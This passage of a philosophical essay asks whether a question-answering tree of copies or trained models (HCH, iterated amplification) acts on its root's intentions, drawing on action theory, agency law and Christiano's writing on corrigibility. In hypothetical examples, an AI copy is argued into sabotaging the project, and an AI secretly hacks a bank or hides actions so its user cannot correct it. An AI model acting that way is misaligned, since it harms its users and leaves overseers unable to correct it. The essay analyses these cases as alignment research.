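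In the low-bandwidth version, preparing the subcalls thoroughly enough to make them tools turns the root into a table entry too, leaving the people who wrote the table as the only agents. A designer could avoid this by putting an ordinary high-bandwidth person at the top and using tables below. The root would then be the only agent in the tree, but the price would still come from the people who wrote the table. Exclusion would be true, but direction would fail at the table entry that determined the answer.

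### The argument from recursion

Suppose instead that the subcalls are ordinary people with plenty of discretion. The delegation view then implies that every subcall that asks its own questions is an agent in its own smaller tree but not in the larger one. In the tree of 780 subcalls, this applies to the 155 above the bottom level.

One way out is to say that only the root of the largest tree is an agent, but then a person could stop being an agent because of something that happened in another office. Suppose the county later sets up its own tree, which consults the town's root about pipes. The person at the town's root gets the same question as before, reads the same replies and writes the same answer, but no longer counts as an agent. This is even stranger in HCH, where every node is Hugh with the same machine. A Hugh who sees only the wording of his question can't tell whether it came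 from outside or from another Hugh. It is hard to believe that whether he is acting for reasons depends on where the question came from, when that makes no difference to anything he thinks or does.

The other way to defend exclusion is to say that agency is relative, but this is true only of an agent's position, not of its capacity to act for reasons. Suppose head office tells a regional manager to save a million dollars, and she decides which branch to close. She is in charge of the branch staff and subordinate to head office, but she can act for reasons in both relationships. If the claim is only that a subcall holds different positions in different trees, it is correct but doesn't support exclusion.

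Whether something is a tool depends on who is using it, because the test always mentions a user. If head office has the sales figures and tells the manager to close the branch with the lowest sales, she is its tool in choosing the branch. If it tells her to save the money however she thinks best, she isn't. So a defender could replace exclusion with the claim that every subcall is a tool *for the root*. This claim is consistent, but a single subcall that isn't the root's tool would refute it.

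The defender also can't show that it is true by checking each node against the one above it. Suppose the node that asked for the price knew that the pricing subcall always returns 20,000 dollars. The subcall is then a tool for that node, but not for the root, which didn't know this. The discretion has moved up a level, to the node that knew the figure and chose to rely on it.

### When a second agent decides

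Even if a subcall decides something for itself, the result might still count as the root's doing. The causal theory of action addresses a similar problem about bodily movements. It holds that a movement is an intentional action if an intention, or some other mental state that gives a reason for it, causes it in the right way. In Donald Davidson's example of the wrong way, a climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the man to fall, but he didn't drop him intentionally.

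Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intention from the patient's brain, then decides to stimulate the nerves so that the body makes exactly the intended movement. The movement matches the intention and would have been different if the intention had been different. Peacocke still denies that the movement is the patient's action, and he rules out any causal chain that runs through another person's intentions.

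John Bishop thought this ruled out too much. In his contrasting case, an assistant holds together the wires that connect the patient's nerves. The assistant also acts intentionally, but the patient still seems to be the one who moves. Buckareff reports in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that Bishop explains the difference by saying that how the body moves remains "wholly up to the neurophysiologist", even if the neurophysiologist has a general policy of matching the patient's intentions. Bishop proposed using feedback to tell the cases apart. For the patient to count as the one who moves, information about how the movement is going must return to the patient's mind if it returns to anyone's.

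A subcall that multiplies two numbers is like the assistant with the wires, while the pricing subcall is more like the neurophysiologist. The tree also seems to fail Bishop's feedback condition. The node that asked for the price receives it, but the root receives only the net figure, so if the root would reject the price, it has no way to notice and ask again.

But feedback alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, Aguilar objects that the neurophysiologist could pass the information back to the patient, just as the assistant could. The patient would then have the feedback, but the neurophysiologist would still be deciding. Similarly, a subcall could choose a price and report it up the tree, and the root would know the price without having chosen it. Aguilar adds that once signals run in both directions, the two people look like parts of one larger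 agential system. That describes an amplified tree rather well, but it suggests the agent is the whole tree, not the person at its root.

The second agent may not need to be present. Buckareff imagines a surgeon implanting a device in someone's brain, programmed to carry out the person's intentions only when those intentions agree with the surgeon's. He argues that the device undermines the person's agency just as the neurophysiologist does, because it implements its designer's intentions by proxy. A price table could likewise implement the intentions of the people who wrote it, so replacing a subcall with a table doesn't necessarily remove the second agent from the chain.

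These cases differ from a tree because they concern moving one's own body, which people normally do directly, whereas getting an answer from helpers is always indirect. People intentionally do many things through other people's decisions. A diplomat's interpreter chooses every word of the translation, but if the translation is faithful, the diplomat has still made the offer. As with the town and its surveyor, what seems to matter is whether a different intention would have led to a different result. A subcall that was trying to find the council's price need not break this link between intention and result, but one with a bias that would have produced 20,000 dollars for any council does. The link does not turn the person who decides into a tool, since the interpreter is plainly an agent.

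A person may be responsible for more than their own actions. In a case Blomberg discusses, a man called Stringer gets Omar to kill Mouzone. If the meaning of "kill" excludes causing a death through someone else's intentional action, then Stringer didn't kill Mouzone, but Blomberg argues that he can still be to blame for what Omar did. Similarly, the person at the root of the town's tree might be responsible for the price even though someone else set it.

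## Intending a judgment and authorising someone else to make it

The price could belong to the person at the root in two ways, even though a subcall chose it. They might have intended it, through a general intention that covered whatever the subcall came up with. Or they might only have authorised the subcall to choose, as someone who signs a power of attorney authorises sales they may never hear about. The delegation view is about what the tree is trying to do, so it requires that the person intended the price. But the everyday cases that make the view sound plausible, such as a company that "does" whatever its managers do, are mostly cases of authorisation.

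### One action, many descriptions

A man sawing a plank may, with the same strokes, be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. Anscombe (1957) uses this example in *Intention* to show that a person can know they are doing something under one description but not under another. She counts an action as intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, roughly the sense that asks for the person's reasons. If the man thinks all the planks are his own, he can say why he is sawing a plank, but if asked why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can only say that he didn't know he was.

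When the person at the root of the town's tree writes "wait", they are advising the council and reporting that acting now would lose 400,000 dollars. They have reasons for doing both. They are also giving advice that prices the harm to a child at 20,000 dollars, but if asked why, they would have to say they didn't know they were doing that. Philosophers dispute whether people must know what they are doing to do it intentionally, but this person also had no aim that favoured 20,000 dollars over 40,000.

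Whether the root knew about the price could matter, even if it didn't want that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adapts another of Anscombe's examples, in which a man takes money to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. On this account he poisons the people in the house intentionally, although he neither intended nor wanted to harm them. The root never saw the price, but if it had seen it and used the net figure anyway, pricing the harm at 20,000 dollars might have counted as something it did intentionally.

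### "Whatever the subcall judged best"

A defender of the delegation view can say that the root intended, more generally, for the subcall to use whatever price it judged best. On this view, the subcall judged 20,000 dollars best, so the root intended that price.

The inference doesn't work as it stands. A diner who asks for whatever the chef recommends has a real intention, and it succeeds if the chef recommends eel, but it doesn't follow that the diner intended to eat eel when they ordered. They may well eat it intentionally once they see it on the plate. The person at the root of the town's tree doesn't get that chance, because they receive only a net figure and never see the judgments behind it.

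There is also a problem with the word "judged". The general intention covers the price only if the subcall did what the intention describes, and this depends on how the subcall arrived at 20,000 dollars. Suppose again that the council would have chosen 40,000:

| How the subcall arrived at $20,000 | "Whatever the subcall judges best" | "Whatever the council would choose" | "Whatever figure comes back" |
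| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It sincerely thought this was the right price | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| It guessed honestly at the council's price and got it wrong | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A bias towards low budgets produced the figure, with no judgment behind it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Only the last wording covers every case, and it would also cover a price of two dollars or a figure a saboteur had planted. A root with that intention would not be trying very hard to help the town. So the defender has to attribute to the root either a specific intention to help, which leaves out some of what the subcalls do, or an intention that covers everything they do but is no longer much of an intention to help.

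### Plans that someone else completes

The defender can make a stronger case using the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of planning. He observed that people usually settle part of a plan and leave the rest for later. For example, a woman decides in March to visit her sister in July without deciding how to get there. Her plan is partial, but it already leads her to turn down work for that week, and she knows she must choose between the train and the car by the summer. When she buys a train ticket, she fills in the plan, so the purchase is clearly connected to her intention in March.

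The person at the root has a plan that is partial in the same way. They intend to find the net benefit and advise the council accordingly, leaving the details for later. On this reading, the subcall that sets a price supplies one of those details.

The train ticket is tied to the woman's earlier plan because she knows the plan when she buys the ticket. She can check whether the two fit and change either one if they don't. The subcall that assesses the harm receives only a question about the harm to one child, not the root's plan.

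The price also doesn't affect the root's later choices the way an intention would. Suppose a subcall in another branch, which deals with the danger of digging up the road outside a school, prices the harm to a child at 60,000 dollars. A single planner who used both prices for similar injuries would have to resolve the inconsistency. But here the conflict is between two subcalls, neither of which has any information about the other. The root never adopted either price, so as far as it knows, it has nothing to resolve.

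Even if only ten of the 780 subcalls each settle a question with two possible answers, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to complete such a plan. Some may result in advice that the town act, and others in advice that it wait. The root's general intention fits them all equally well, so it can't explain why the tree ended up with one rather than another.

### How far the root's purpose reaches

A root could still influence choices that it doesn't make if every helper tried to serve the purpose behind the question. This is roughly what Christiano hoped for. He said that corrigibility has one role in the finished system and another inside the tree, where each subcall should be corrigible to whoever asked its question, who need not be the person the finished system serves. In *Corrigibility*, he made corrigibility the property his inductive argument should preserve.

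A chain of helpers can fail to serve the person at the top even if each helper is corrigible to the one above. Each node's motives limit how well its helpers serve the nodes above it, just as the engineers' motives limit how well the system they build serves its users. Even a node with perfect motives can leave out of its question what the answer is for.

Someone objected to Christiano that a system can't be corrigible to the person asking if it doesn't know who is asking. He proposed putting this information in the question, as in his example of Alice. This seems right, but it means that the question's wording has to convey the purpose, and a node further down has to restate that purpose.

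Consider two ways to ask for the price:

- "What is the harm to one child worth in dollars?"
- "The town council is deciding whether to replace its lead pipes this year. What price would the council put on the harm to one child?"

A helper who receives the first question might reasonably reply with the cost of medical treatment, a typical court award, or the child's lost earnings. None of these misreads the question. A helper who receives the second knows what to estimate, and might look up what the council has paid in the past to prevent similar injuries. A council that cared more about children's health would tend to get a higher figure from the second question, so the council's values would be guiding the answer. If the helper still replied with 20,000 dollars, that would be a mistake by the question's own standard.

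The first wording has ten words and the second has 25, so only the first would fit in the low-bandwidth version, which has a limit of about ten words. The node that writes the question also needs information about the council. It was asked how much harm a year's delay would do, and if that question didn't mention the council and the node has no pointer back to the original question, it can only guess.

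In *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book, Thompson (1998) notes that asking someone "Why?" brings out descriptions of their action in the reverse of the order in which they reasoned from end to means. Someone working alone on the town's problem would reason from advising the council, to finding the net benefit, to pricing the harm. Asked why they are pricing the harm, they can retrace those steps. In a tree, the reasoning passes down through questions put to different nodes, and a subcall can retrace it only as far as its own question allows. Given the ten-word question, it can say only that it is pricing the harm because someone asked.

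Information can also be lost on the way back up the tree. A corrigible subcall might add that its price is a guess and that other figures are defensible, but this warning helps the root only if the two nodes in between pass it on. Suppose each message has a 90 percent chance of keeping the important part, independently of the others. The purpose then survives the three messages down to the pricing subcall about 73 percent of the time (0.9³), and a warning is equally likely to survive the three messages back up. Both survive only about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶).

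Christiano later doubted whether corrigibility is the right idea for what happens inside a tree, but he didn't fully explain why. One possible reason is that many subcalls are too small for the idea to apply. It is hard to say what it would mean for a worker who adds three numbers to keep anyone informed and in control. If the doubt is justified, the defender loses the most natural account of how the root's purpose could reach the bottom of the tree. Even if it isn't, the purpose reaches the bottom only to the extent that the questions convey it.

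### Authors, actors and proxies

A person can authorise much more than they intend. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguished the actor, who speaks or acts for someone else, from the author, who owns what the actor says and does. An agreement the actor makes binds the author as if the author had made it in person, unless it exceeds the authority the author gave. Owning an action in this sense means having to answer for it, whether or not one thought of it.

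Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, gives a modern account of how one person can act through another. In the simplest case, a spokesperson delivers a message that the members of a group have agreed word for word, so the group intends exactly what the spokesperson announces. But many proxies have much more freedom. If an investor gives someone a power of attorney to manage her money as they think best, Ludwig says that she counts as buying and selling whatever they buy and sell in her name. She intentionally manages her investments through a proxy, but she doesn't intentionally make the particular trades. Similarly, a club that leaves hiring to its president doesn't intentionally hire John Smith, although the president does and the club becomes his employer.

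This fits the price quite well. At most, the root intentionally had the harm priced. It did not intentionally price it at 20,000 dollars.

Ludwig also allows that a proxy may appoint further proxies, and he thinks people can authorise arrangements without knowing the details, much as they can accept a contract without reading the small print. So it may not matter that the root didn't know anyone would ask for a price. By using the tree, it could have authorised whatever questions turned out to be necessary.

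The comparison with a tree is weaker because Ludwig's proxies deal with outsiders who recognise their role, whereas the pricing subcall deals only with the node that asked for the price. The subcall is more like a broker's research assistant than the broker. The person at the root, who gives the town an answer, most resembles a proxy.

It also matters who did the authorising. A court-appointed guardian may sell a child's property in the child's name, but Ludwig denies that the child sells it by proxy, because the child never authorised the guardian. If the root is a trained model and an engineer decided how the tree would work, the engineer may have done most of the authorising. The subcalls would then act in the root's name without being its proxies.

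The delegation view faces a more basic difficulty, because only someone who can act for another can be authorised to do so. For Ludwig, a proxy has to accept the role and exercise their own agency in it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US law on acting for others, similarly defines agency as a relationship to which both sides consent. (Lawyers call the helper the "agent" and the person they act for the "principal", so in a tree the root would be the principal.) A calculator can't consent, so no one can give it a power of attorney. If the subcalls are the root's proxies, they are agents in their own right, and the exclusion claim is false. *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) likewise treats principals and proxies as separate contributors to a joint action, and considers what makes each responsible for their part.

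### What the law would make of the price

Law is a useful test because courts decide cases in which the knowledge, choices and signature that usually belong to one person are spread over several. But courts also try to be fair to outsiders, so a rule that binds a principal isn't necessarily evidence of what the principal intended. For example, under the Restatement, an agent without actual authority can bind a principal who led someone else to reasonably believe that the agent had it.

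Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated. A helper who receives only the ten-word pricing question could reasonably believe that the person asking would accept any defensible figure, but one who receives the longer version could not reasonably substitute their own view for the council's. So, oddly, the shorter question, which omits the purpose, gives the subcall more authority and less direction. The broad authority that a defender relies on to make the price the root's own also lets the subcall ignore what the root wants.

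Under the Restatement, the helper's own intentions also matter. An employer is liable for harm that an employee wrongfully causes within the scope of the job, even if the employer didn't intend it. But the scope excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. To decide whether the employer is liable, a court may therefore have to find out what the employee was trying to do, which would be unnecessary if the employer's intention were the only one in the organisation.

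The argument that the root adopts every contribution it lets stand resembles the legal doctrine of ratification, or approval after the fact. DeMott's *Ratification* contrasts this with authority given in advance, which can be very general and doesn't require the principal to approve each deal. Ratification must be specific, and the principal must know all the material facts. DeMott discusses a client whose lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client then recovered the same amount from the state bar's client protection fund. The insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court held that he had not clearly ratified it, since nothing he signed indicated that he was approving what the lawyer had done. Similarly, a root that accepts a net figure hasn't necessarily approved the price inside it.

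A US appeals court applied the knowledge requirement to a chain of businesses about as deep as the town's tree. Three payday lenders bought sales leads from LeadPile, which got them from Click Media. Click Media paid a publisher, AC Referral, which sent an unlawful text message to Flemming Kristensen. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, Judge Ikuta (2018) held that the lenders and LeadPile couldn't have ratified the message, because AC Referral was not their agent and had never claimed to be. AC Referral was Click Media's agent, but Click Media hadn't ratified the message either, because it did not know that the messages were unlawful and had seen nothing that would have made a reasonable person investigate.

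The comparison is imperfect because subcalls in a tree may make further subcalls. The one that set the price is therefore probably closer to what the Restatement calls a subagent, someone an agent is authorised to appoint and who is also the principal's agent. But what the root knew would still matter.

The knowledge requirement has an exception that could apply to the root. A principal who has reason to be suspicious but approves without investigating takes on the risk of what they would have found. Ikuta repeats the Restatement's example of a principal who knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and approves its purchase without inspecting it. If the chandelier turns out to need expensive rewiring, the principal is still bound by the approval. Perhaps the person at the root should have been suspicious too. A net benefit in dollars, in a decision about children's health, has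 to include a price for the harm, and a careful person might have asked what it was. But even if this makes the root answerable for the price, it doesn't make the price intentional, just as the buyer of the chandelier didn't intend to buy bad wiring. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, is stricter and requires a conscious decision with full knowledge of the relevant events, so by that standard the root has not ratified the price.

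In the Court of Appeal case *Armstrong and Another v. Strain and Others* (1952), a couple who had bought a bungalow in England tried to combine two people's states of mind into one, which no one did in the previous cases. They had paid 2,400 pounds for it after an estate agent, Skinner, told them that any building society would lend 1,200 pounds on it. This was untrue, because the building had a history of subsidence. The seller, Strain, knew about the subsidence but didn't know that Skinner was making the statement, and Skinner didn't know about the subsidence. The buyers argued that a principal and agent are one person in law, so Strain's knowledge and Skinner's statement together amounted to fraud.

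The trial judge, Devlin, rejected this, and the Court of Appeal agreed with him. He said there was "no way of combining an innocent principal and agent" to produce dishonesty, even though pieces of knowledge may add up. In the trial judgment, *Armstrong v Strain*, he also distinguished a fact that someone has stored in their memory from one they are fully conscious of. Only the second kind of knowledge is enough for deceit, which makes it even harder to assemble the required state of mind from two people.

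The ruling rejects "principal and agent are one", which is close to the identity claim. It blocks both adding the parties' minds together and attributing one party's intention to the other. The first point might help a defender of the identity claim, since perhaps the tree as a whole then has no extra intention, which leaves the root's. But the second is a problem for the defender. Strain did not acquire Skinner's intention to make the statement by employing him, and it is hard to see why the root should acquire a subcall's intention to use a low price by asking it a question.

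The same case describes two arrangements in which a fraud does pass through an innocent person. In the first, if Strain had deliberately kept Skinner ignorant so that he would mislead buyers, Strain would have been liable, because the dishonest plan would have been his. A root could do this with a tree by wording its questions so that honest helpers returned a conveniently low price. In the second, an agent makes a fraudulent statement to an innocent principal, who passes it on, and the principal is liable even though the dishonesty is the agent's. Similarly, if a subcall in the town's tree underpriced the harm on purpose and everyone above it reported the result in good faith, the root would be answerable for a deception it never intended.

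When a fixed program makes a contract without the parties' involvement, it is unclear whose state of mind matters. In 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled in a dispute between the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine and a trader, B2C2, over contracts that programs had made at prices far from the market's. The programs were deterministic, so the same input always gave the same output. The contracts were valid even though the parties hadn't known that they would be made or on what terms. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited the other's mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew, from the time of writing the program until the contract was made.

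Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting just before the deal and to consider what they would have agreed with the information then available. The court called this wholly artificial, since the parties had chosen a method that gave them no last look at the terms. A defender of the delegation view couldn't use a similar thought experiment to show that the root intended the price. Someone who would have approved a price if asked hasn't thereby intended it, and this root might not have approved it anyway.

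If the pricing subcall is a fixed table, we can apply the ruling by looking to whoever wrote the entry. The ruling is less helpful if the subcall is a trained model, because the court looked to the programmer on the grounds that a deterministic program generally does only what someone has programmed it to do.

### A general intention is still an intention

Authorisation gives some support to a weakened form of the identity claim, one of the four claims in the delegation view. It can make the tree's actions count as the root's and make the root answerable for the result, but it doesn't show that the root intended everything that went into that result. It can support the direction claim only where the authority comes with instructions that reach the subcalls. It counts against the exclusion claim because it requires a second agent.

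Authorising someone else to make a judgment doesn't support the safety claim. Under the Restatement, a principal's consent excuses disloyal conduct only if the agent discloses the material facts, acts in good faith and deals fairly. The consent must also cover either a specific act or a type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. An investor who tells her broker to use his judgment hasn't agreed to let him buy from himself at a bad price. Likewise, a root that lets a subcall choose a price hasn't agreed to a price that serves some other aim, and the root's good intentions don't prevent the subcall from choosing one.

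The defender's best reply is that a general intention is still an intention. Ludwig's investor is managing her investments even though she didn't choose each bond. Most intentions leave some details open. A man who intends to walk home doesn't intend to take exactly 1,312 steps, but he is still the one who walks home. So the person at the root can intend to advise the council well, and the tree can be trying to do the same thing, even if that person never thought about a price.

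This seems right, but it shows only that the identity claim could be true at a general level, where the tree's intention is "to advise the council" and everything below that is detail. That description fits a tree whose subcall made an honest guess at the council's price and also one whose subcall was pushing for low budgets, and the council needs to know which it has. Similarly, an investor is still managing her savings in this general sense even if her broker keeps buying his cousin's worthless shares.

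## Whether a copy's judgment counts as the root's own

The broker can cheat his client because he is a different person with a cousin of his own. In HCH no one is in that position. Every subcall is a copy of the root, with the same memories, values and habits of thought. A defender of the delegation view can therefore say that a copy's judgment needs no authorising, because it is already the root's:

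1. Every subcall is a copy of the root.
2. A copy judges a question as the root would have judged it in the copy's place.
3. A judgment that the root would have made is the root's own.
4. So every judgment in the tree is the root's own.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano relies on something like the first two steps. If many copies of him worked on a problem together, he would expect each one to make an honest effort to help the group reach its goal and correct its mistakes. That seems right, but it describes cooperation among many agents, so it doesn't support the exclusion claim. The relation is also symmetrical, since the root and a copy would each have judged as the other did if they had swapped places. If this makes the copy's price the root's own, it also makes the root's final answer the copy's own, and the person at the top is no longer special.

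Copying doesn't preserve every aim, either. If the root wants to be home by five, each copy wants to get itself home by five, not to get the root home. In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano says that an AI trained to imitate someone who was simply trying to get what they want wouldn't be corrigible. So the argument works only if the root is set on helping whoever asks.

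Even then, the third step assigns the root intentions that the root doesn't have. One attack Christiano worries about is a clever argument that convinces a copy of him to sabotage the project. That copy does what the root would have done in its place. If that makes the sabotage the root's own, then a root who has never seen the argument and is trying to help also intends the sabotage.

### One person, several prices

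Being "in the copy's place" includes knowing only what the copy knows. Suppose the person at the root of the town's tree is asked, with no explanation, what the harm to one child is worth in dollars. They think of compensation, add up medical bills and extra tutoring, and answer $20,000. If they learn that the council is deciding whether to prevent the harm, they say $40,000. If they also learn that another branch has priced a similar injury at $60,000, they settle on $50,000.

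| What the person knows | Price per child | Net benefit of acting now | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the question | $20,000 | −$400,000 | Wait |
| The figure is for a decision about prevention | $40,000 | +$400,000 | Act this year |
| Another branch used $60,000 for a similar injury | $50,000 | +$800,000 | Act this year |

This person can reasonably give one figure for compensation and another for prevention. Viscusi (2000) argues in *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life* that the value-of-life estimates regulators use are the wrong measure of compensation in court, because they are based on preventing deaths rather than insuring against them.

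Real judgments can also change in a way similar to the last row. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, studied punitive damages and the amounts people would pay to protect public goods. People who considered a case alone compared it mainly with other cases of the same kind, and their judgments shifted when they had to compare it with a different kind of harm. Their separate judgments formed a pattern that they themselves would have rejected if they had seen it whole. Turning moral judgments into dollars made this worse, because people have no shared principle or intuition for doing it.

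The argument from copies therefore uses "what the root would have judged" in two senses. The copy's 20,000 dollars is what the root would say knowing only the question. The figure with the best claim to be the root's own is the one they would give knowing what it was for, and no one in the tree gave it. More context may not always improve a judgment. *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, by Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, responds to Mark Kelman, who questions how much coherence matters. But even if the isolated judgment were better, it would still differ from the one the root would make with the context they actually have.

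One remedy is to tell every copy what its answer is for, but this conflicts with Christiano's plan to protect the copies from attacks by breaking questions into pieces too simple to contain one. He defines the complexity of a question Q as −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the chance that a certain random process produces Q. Half the time, this process picks a random question and then takes one of its subquestions. A subquestion that could have come from many different questions is therefore likely to be produced, so it counts as simple.

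If each question has N subquestions, this guarantees that a subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as the parent has less than 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the questions that could have led to the subquestion. For N = 16, Christiano says that the subquestion must throw out about five bits of information about its parent. For the town's tree, with five subquestions per node, the figure is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. "When did this happen?" throws out a lot, since its parent might be about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. But anyone who reads a question that mentions the council and its lead pipes can guess where it came from, so it throws out little.

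Christiano is sure that this definition isn't quite right, and a subquestion can also be simple for other reasons. So a tree might be both secure and well informed. But in this design the copies' ignorance of the purpose is partly deliberate.

### The impoverished overseer

Giving a copy the missing facts might not be enough, because people can use some of their knowledge only on whole tasks. Wei Dai's example is translation. Someone fluent in French and English can translate a sentence on reading it, but can't write down most of the knowledge they use to do so. If a tree splits the sentence into fragments and gives each to a different copy, every copy still has that knowledge, but none sees enough of the sentence to use it.

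Christiano accepts this and proposes "to go on breaking tasks down anyway", although the translations will get worse. After enough steps, the system may have no knowledge of French and be able to offer only advice such as consulting a dictionary. He calls this system an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries. He hopes that enough copies of it could still learn what they need from outside sources, including human experts.

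Wei Dai thinks the same loss would affect the abilities to understand a request and to know how to help, which matter more here than French. Sentences are often ambiguous in ways that only a fluent reader notices, so an impoverished overseer would take them too literally without realising it. Wei Dai finds that when he tries to help someone and keep them in control, he builds a model of the person from everything he knows about them and about people in general. He uses it to interpret the request, then looks for an action that balances the request against the person's values and their control over the outcome. He can't put most of this into words, so he couldn't divide it into pieces to delegate.

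Another commenter, zhukeepa, gives an everyday example. An awkward friend goes on dates with clever replies written on slips of paper and reads from them when he is stuck. It is easy to tell him to stop, but hard to explain what is wrong with it in a way that would keep him from making similar mistakes.

Learning these abilities from outside doesn't obviously solve the problem. Wei Dai argues that if the system learns from people in large chunks, it may corrupt them and then learn from them in that state, while if it learns in small chunks, it misses the same knowledge as before. If he is right, a copy identical to the root can still judge very differently from how the root would when working on the whole problem. In the town's tree, a ten-word question might not bring out the root's sense of what the council cares about.

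### Mistakes of competence

Christiano replies that such errors are failures of competence, not of intent. Wei Dai gives another commenter an example in which he asks his AI to make him some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that this is against his morals. Christiano doesn't consider this AI incorrigible, but he would if it had hidden the hack because it knew that its user would otherwise correct it. He expects a reasonably competent system to avoid the mistake anyway.

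By this standard, a copy is still trying to help if it prices the harm at 20,000 dollars because it is thinking of compensation, but not if it leaves out its doubts because it expects the root to object. Bad advice from the tree therefore isn't enough to show that there was a bad motive somewhere inside it.

The copy's good faith supports the identity claim less. Suppose a pharmacist misreads a doctor's handwriting and hands over the wrong drug. The pharmacist was trying to do what the doctor wanted, but the doctor never intended the patient to have that drug. Likewise, the copy's good faith makes the price an honest mistake, but it doesn't make it the root's judgment. The root and the copy share only a general aim of being helpful, which a tree of conscientious strangers could share too.

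The reply also gets weaker as the overseer gets more impoverished. On Christiano's *de dicto* reading, a copy only needs to aim at whatever the person asking wants, even if it has a very poor idea of what that is. But the poorer the idea, the less the aim affects the answer. Wei Dai asked how severe such errors could be before the system no longer counted as trying to do what he wanted. Christiano said he had no more formal definition to offer.

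### What the root would have agreed to

The third step of the argument would be doubtful even if every copy were perfectly informed, because it treats a judgment the root would have made as one the root did make. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, raised a similar objection to John Rawls, who defended his principles of justice on the ground that people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

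Dworkin imagines that on Monday he didn't know what his painting was worth and would have sold it for 100 dollars. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court shouldn't make him sell it at that price on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to it on Monday. The root who would have said 20,000 dollars, if asked without knowing the purpose, is in much the same position. Dworkin was writing about when it is fair to hold people to terms, not about whose judgment something is. But if an agreement doesn't bind someone because it is only hypothetical, it would be odd to count it as their own decision.

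Dworkin also thinks that hypothetical agreement often adds nothing to the reasons behind it. If two poker players discover the deck is a card short, one may say the other would have agreed beforehand to throw in such a hand, but this is only a way of saying that throwing it in is fair. Likewise, "the root would have said 40,000" may be good evidence that 40,000 is a sensible price, but it isn't a report of anything the root decided.

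He allows an exception for a doctor who gives blood to an unconscious man who would have consented, because the man's will was inclined towards the transfusion at the time and in the circumstances of the decision. A defender might apply this exception to the root, which can't attend to 780 subcalls. The exception would then support a price of 40,000 dollars rather than the 20,000 the copy returned, because the root's circumstances at the time include knowing what the price is for.

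The best reply to Dworkin comes from Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. He proposes that something hypothetical can replace the real thing if it serves the purpose we wanted the real thing for. Hypothetical water fails because it doesn't quench thirst. Consent can serve two purposes. One, which Enoch calls non-alienation, is to protect people from treatment that goes against their deepest commitments. The other is sovereignty, or having the last say.

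Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a committed Christian Scientist, and the other is afraid of needles and wishes he weren't. Enoch thinks it is clearly worse to give blood to the first, although neither has refused, because her refusal would express who she is. So what someone would say under other conditions can matter, at least if those conditions bring out the commitments they identify with. But it can't replace sovereignty. If Enoch asks his daughter for the salt and she withholds it for the sake of his health, she can't justify this by saying that he would have decided differently under other conditions.

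He also has an answer to the poker example. A patient might agree to a transfusion because she fears death or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor needn't know which. The treatment can be permissible because she would agree to it, whatever her reasons.

Enoch's distinction preserves part of the argument from copies. If the town only wants a price that fits the root's values, a well-informed copy can supply one, and it doesn't matter much who produced the figure. But if the town wants the root to have the last say, a copy isn't enough. The identity claim differs from both, because it requires the tree's intention to be the root's actual intention. A hypothetical intention doesn't guide anything. The tree is guided by the copy's own intention, which at best matches the root's.

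Safety may require only that each copy's judgment match the root's. But that match depends on what the copy knows and whether the fragment of the question it sees prompts it to apply the right values. The person at the root can't guarantee either just by having good intentions.

### When the copies are trained models

In any system that someone could build, the subcalls are distilled models, so the first step of the argument is false and the second step needs its own evidence. A perfect copy judges as the root would in its place because it is the same in every relevant respect, but a trained model does so only if training succeeded, and only on questions to which that success generalizes.

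Even the training target isn't quite the root's own judgment. In the 2018 training loop, the model learns from answers that already rely on an earlier version of itself, so the figure it puts on a child's injury estimates what an earlier tree would have said. Anyone who calls this the root's judgment has to show that the earlier tree's judgments were the root's own, and likewise for every round before it.

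A model can match a person's answers on every training question for different reasons. Suppose the cheaper option was right in every budget question the model saw. A model that had learned to favour low budgets would give the same answers as one that had learned to estimate what a council wants. Their answers would differ on a question where the council wants the more expensive option, such as whether to replace lead pipes.

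Testing helps, but a large tree requires many tests. If a model matches the root on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, its true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a tree of 780 subcalls would contain 2.3 disagreements on average and have a 90 percent chance of at least one. These figures assume that the questions inside the tree resemble the test questions, and that the root knew what the test questions were for when answering them. Otherwise, the tests would show only that the model shares the root's answers to fragments.

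Zhukeepa thinks that trained models differ in kind from copies. On this view, a helper that starts as a clone can predict any judgment its original would make, while one trained from scratch will be either "too dumb to understand you, or too smart to be trustworthy". Christiano disagrees with much of this reasoning. He accepts that AI systems will probably generalise differently from humans, but doesn't think that making them generalise like humans is the only way to keep them under control, or an especially promising one. If he is right, a tree of trained models could be safe even though its subcalls don't judge as the root would, and the argument from copies wouldn't help explain why.

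## Answers that the root cannot check

Subcalls that judge differently from the root would matter less if the root could catch their mistakes. Whether the root can catch them depends on what checking an answer requires.

### Unread, expensive, or beyond the root

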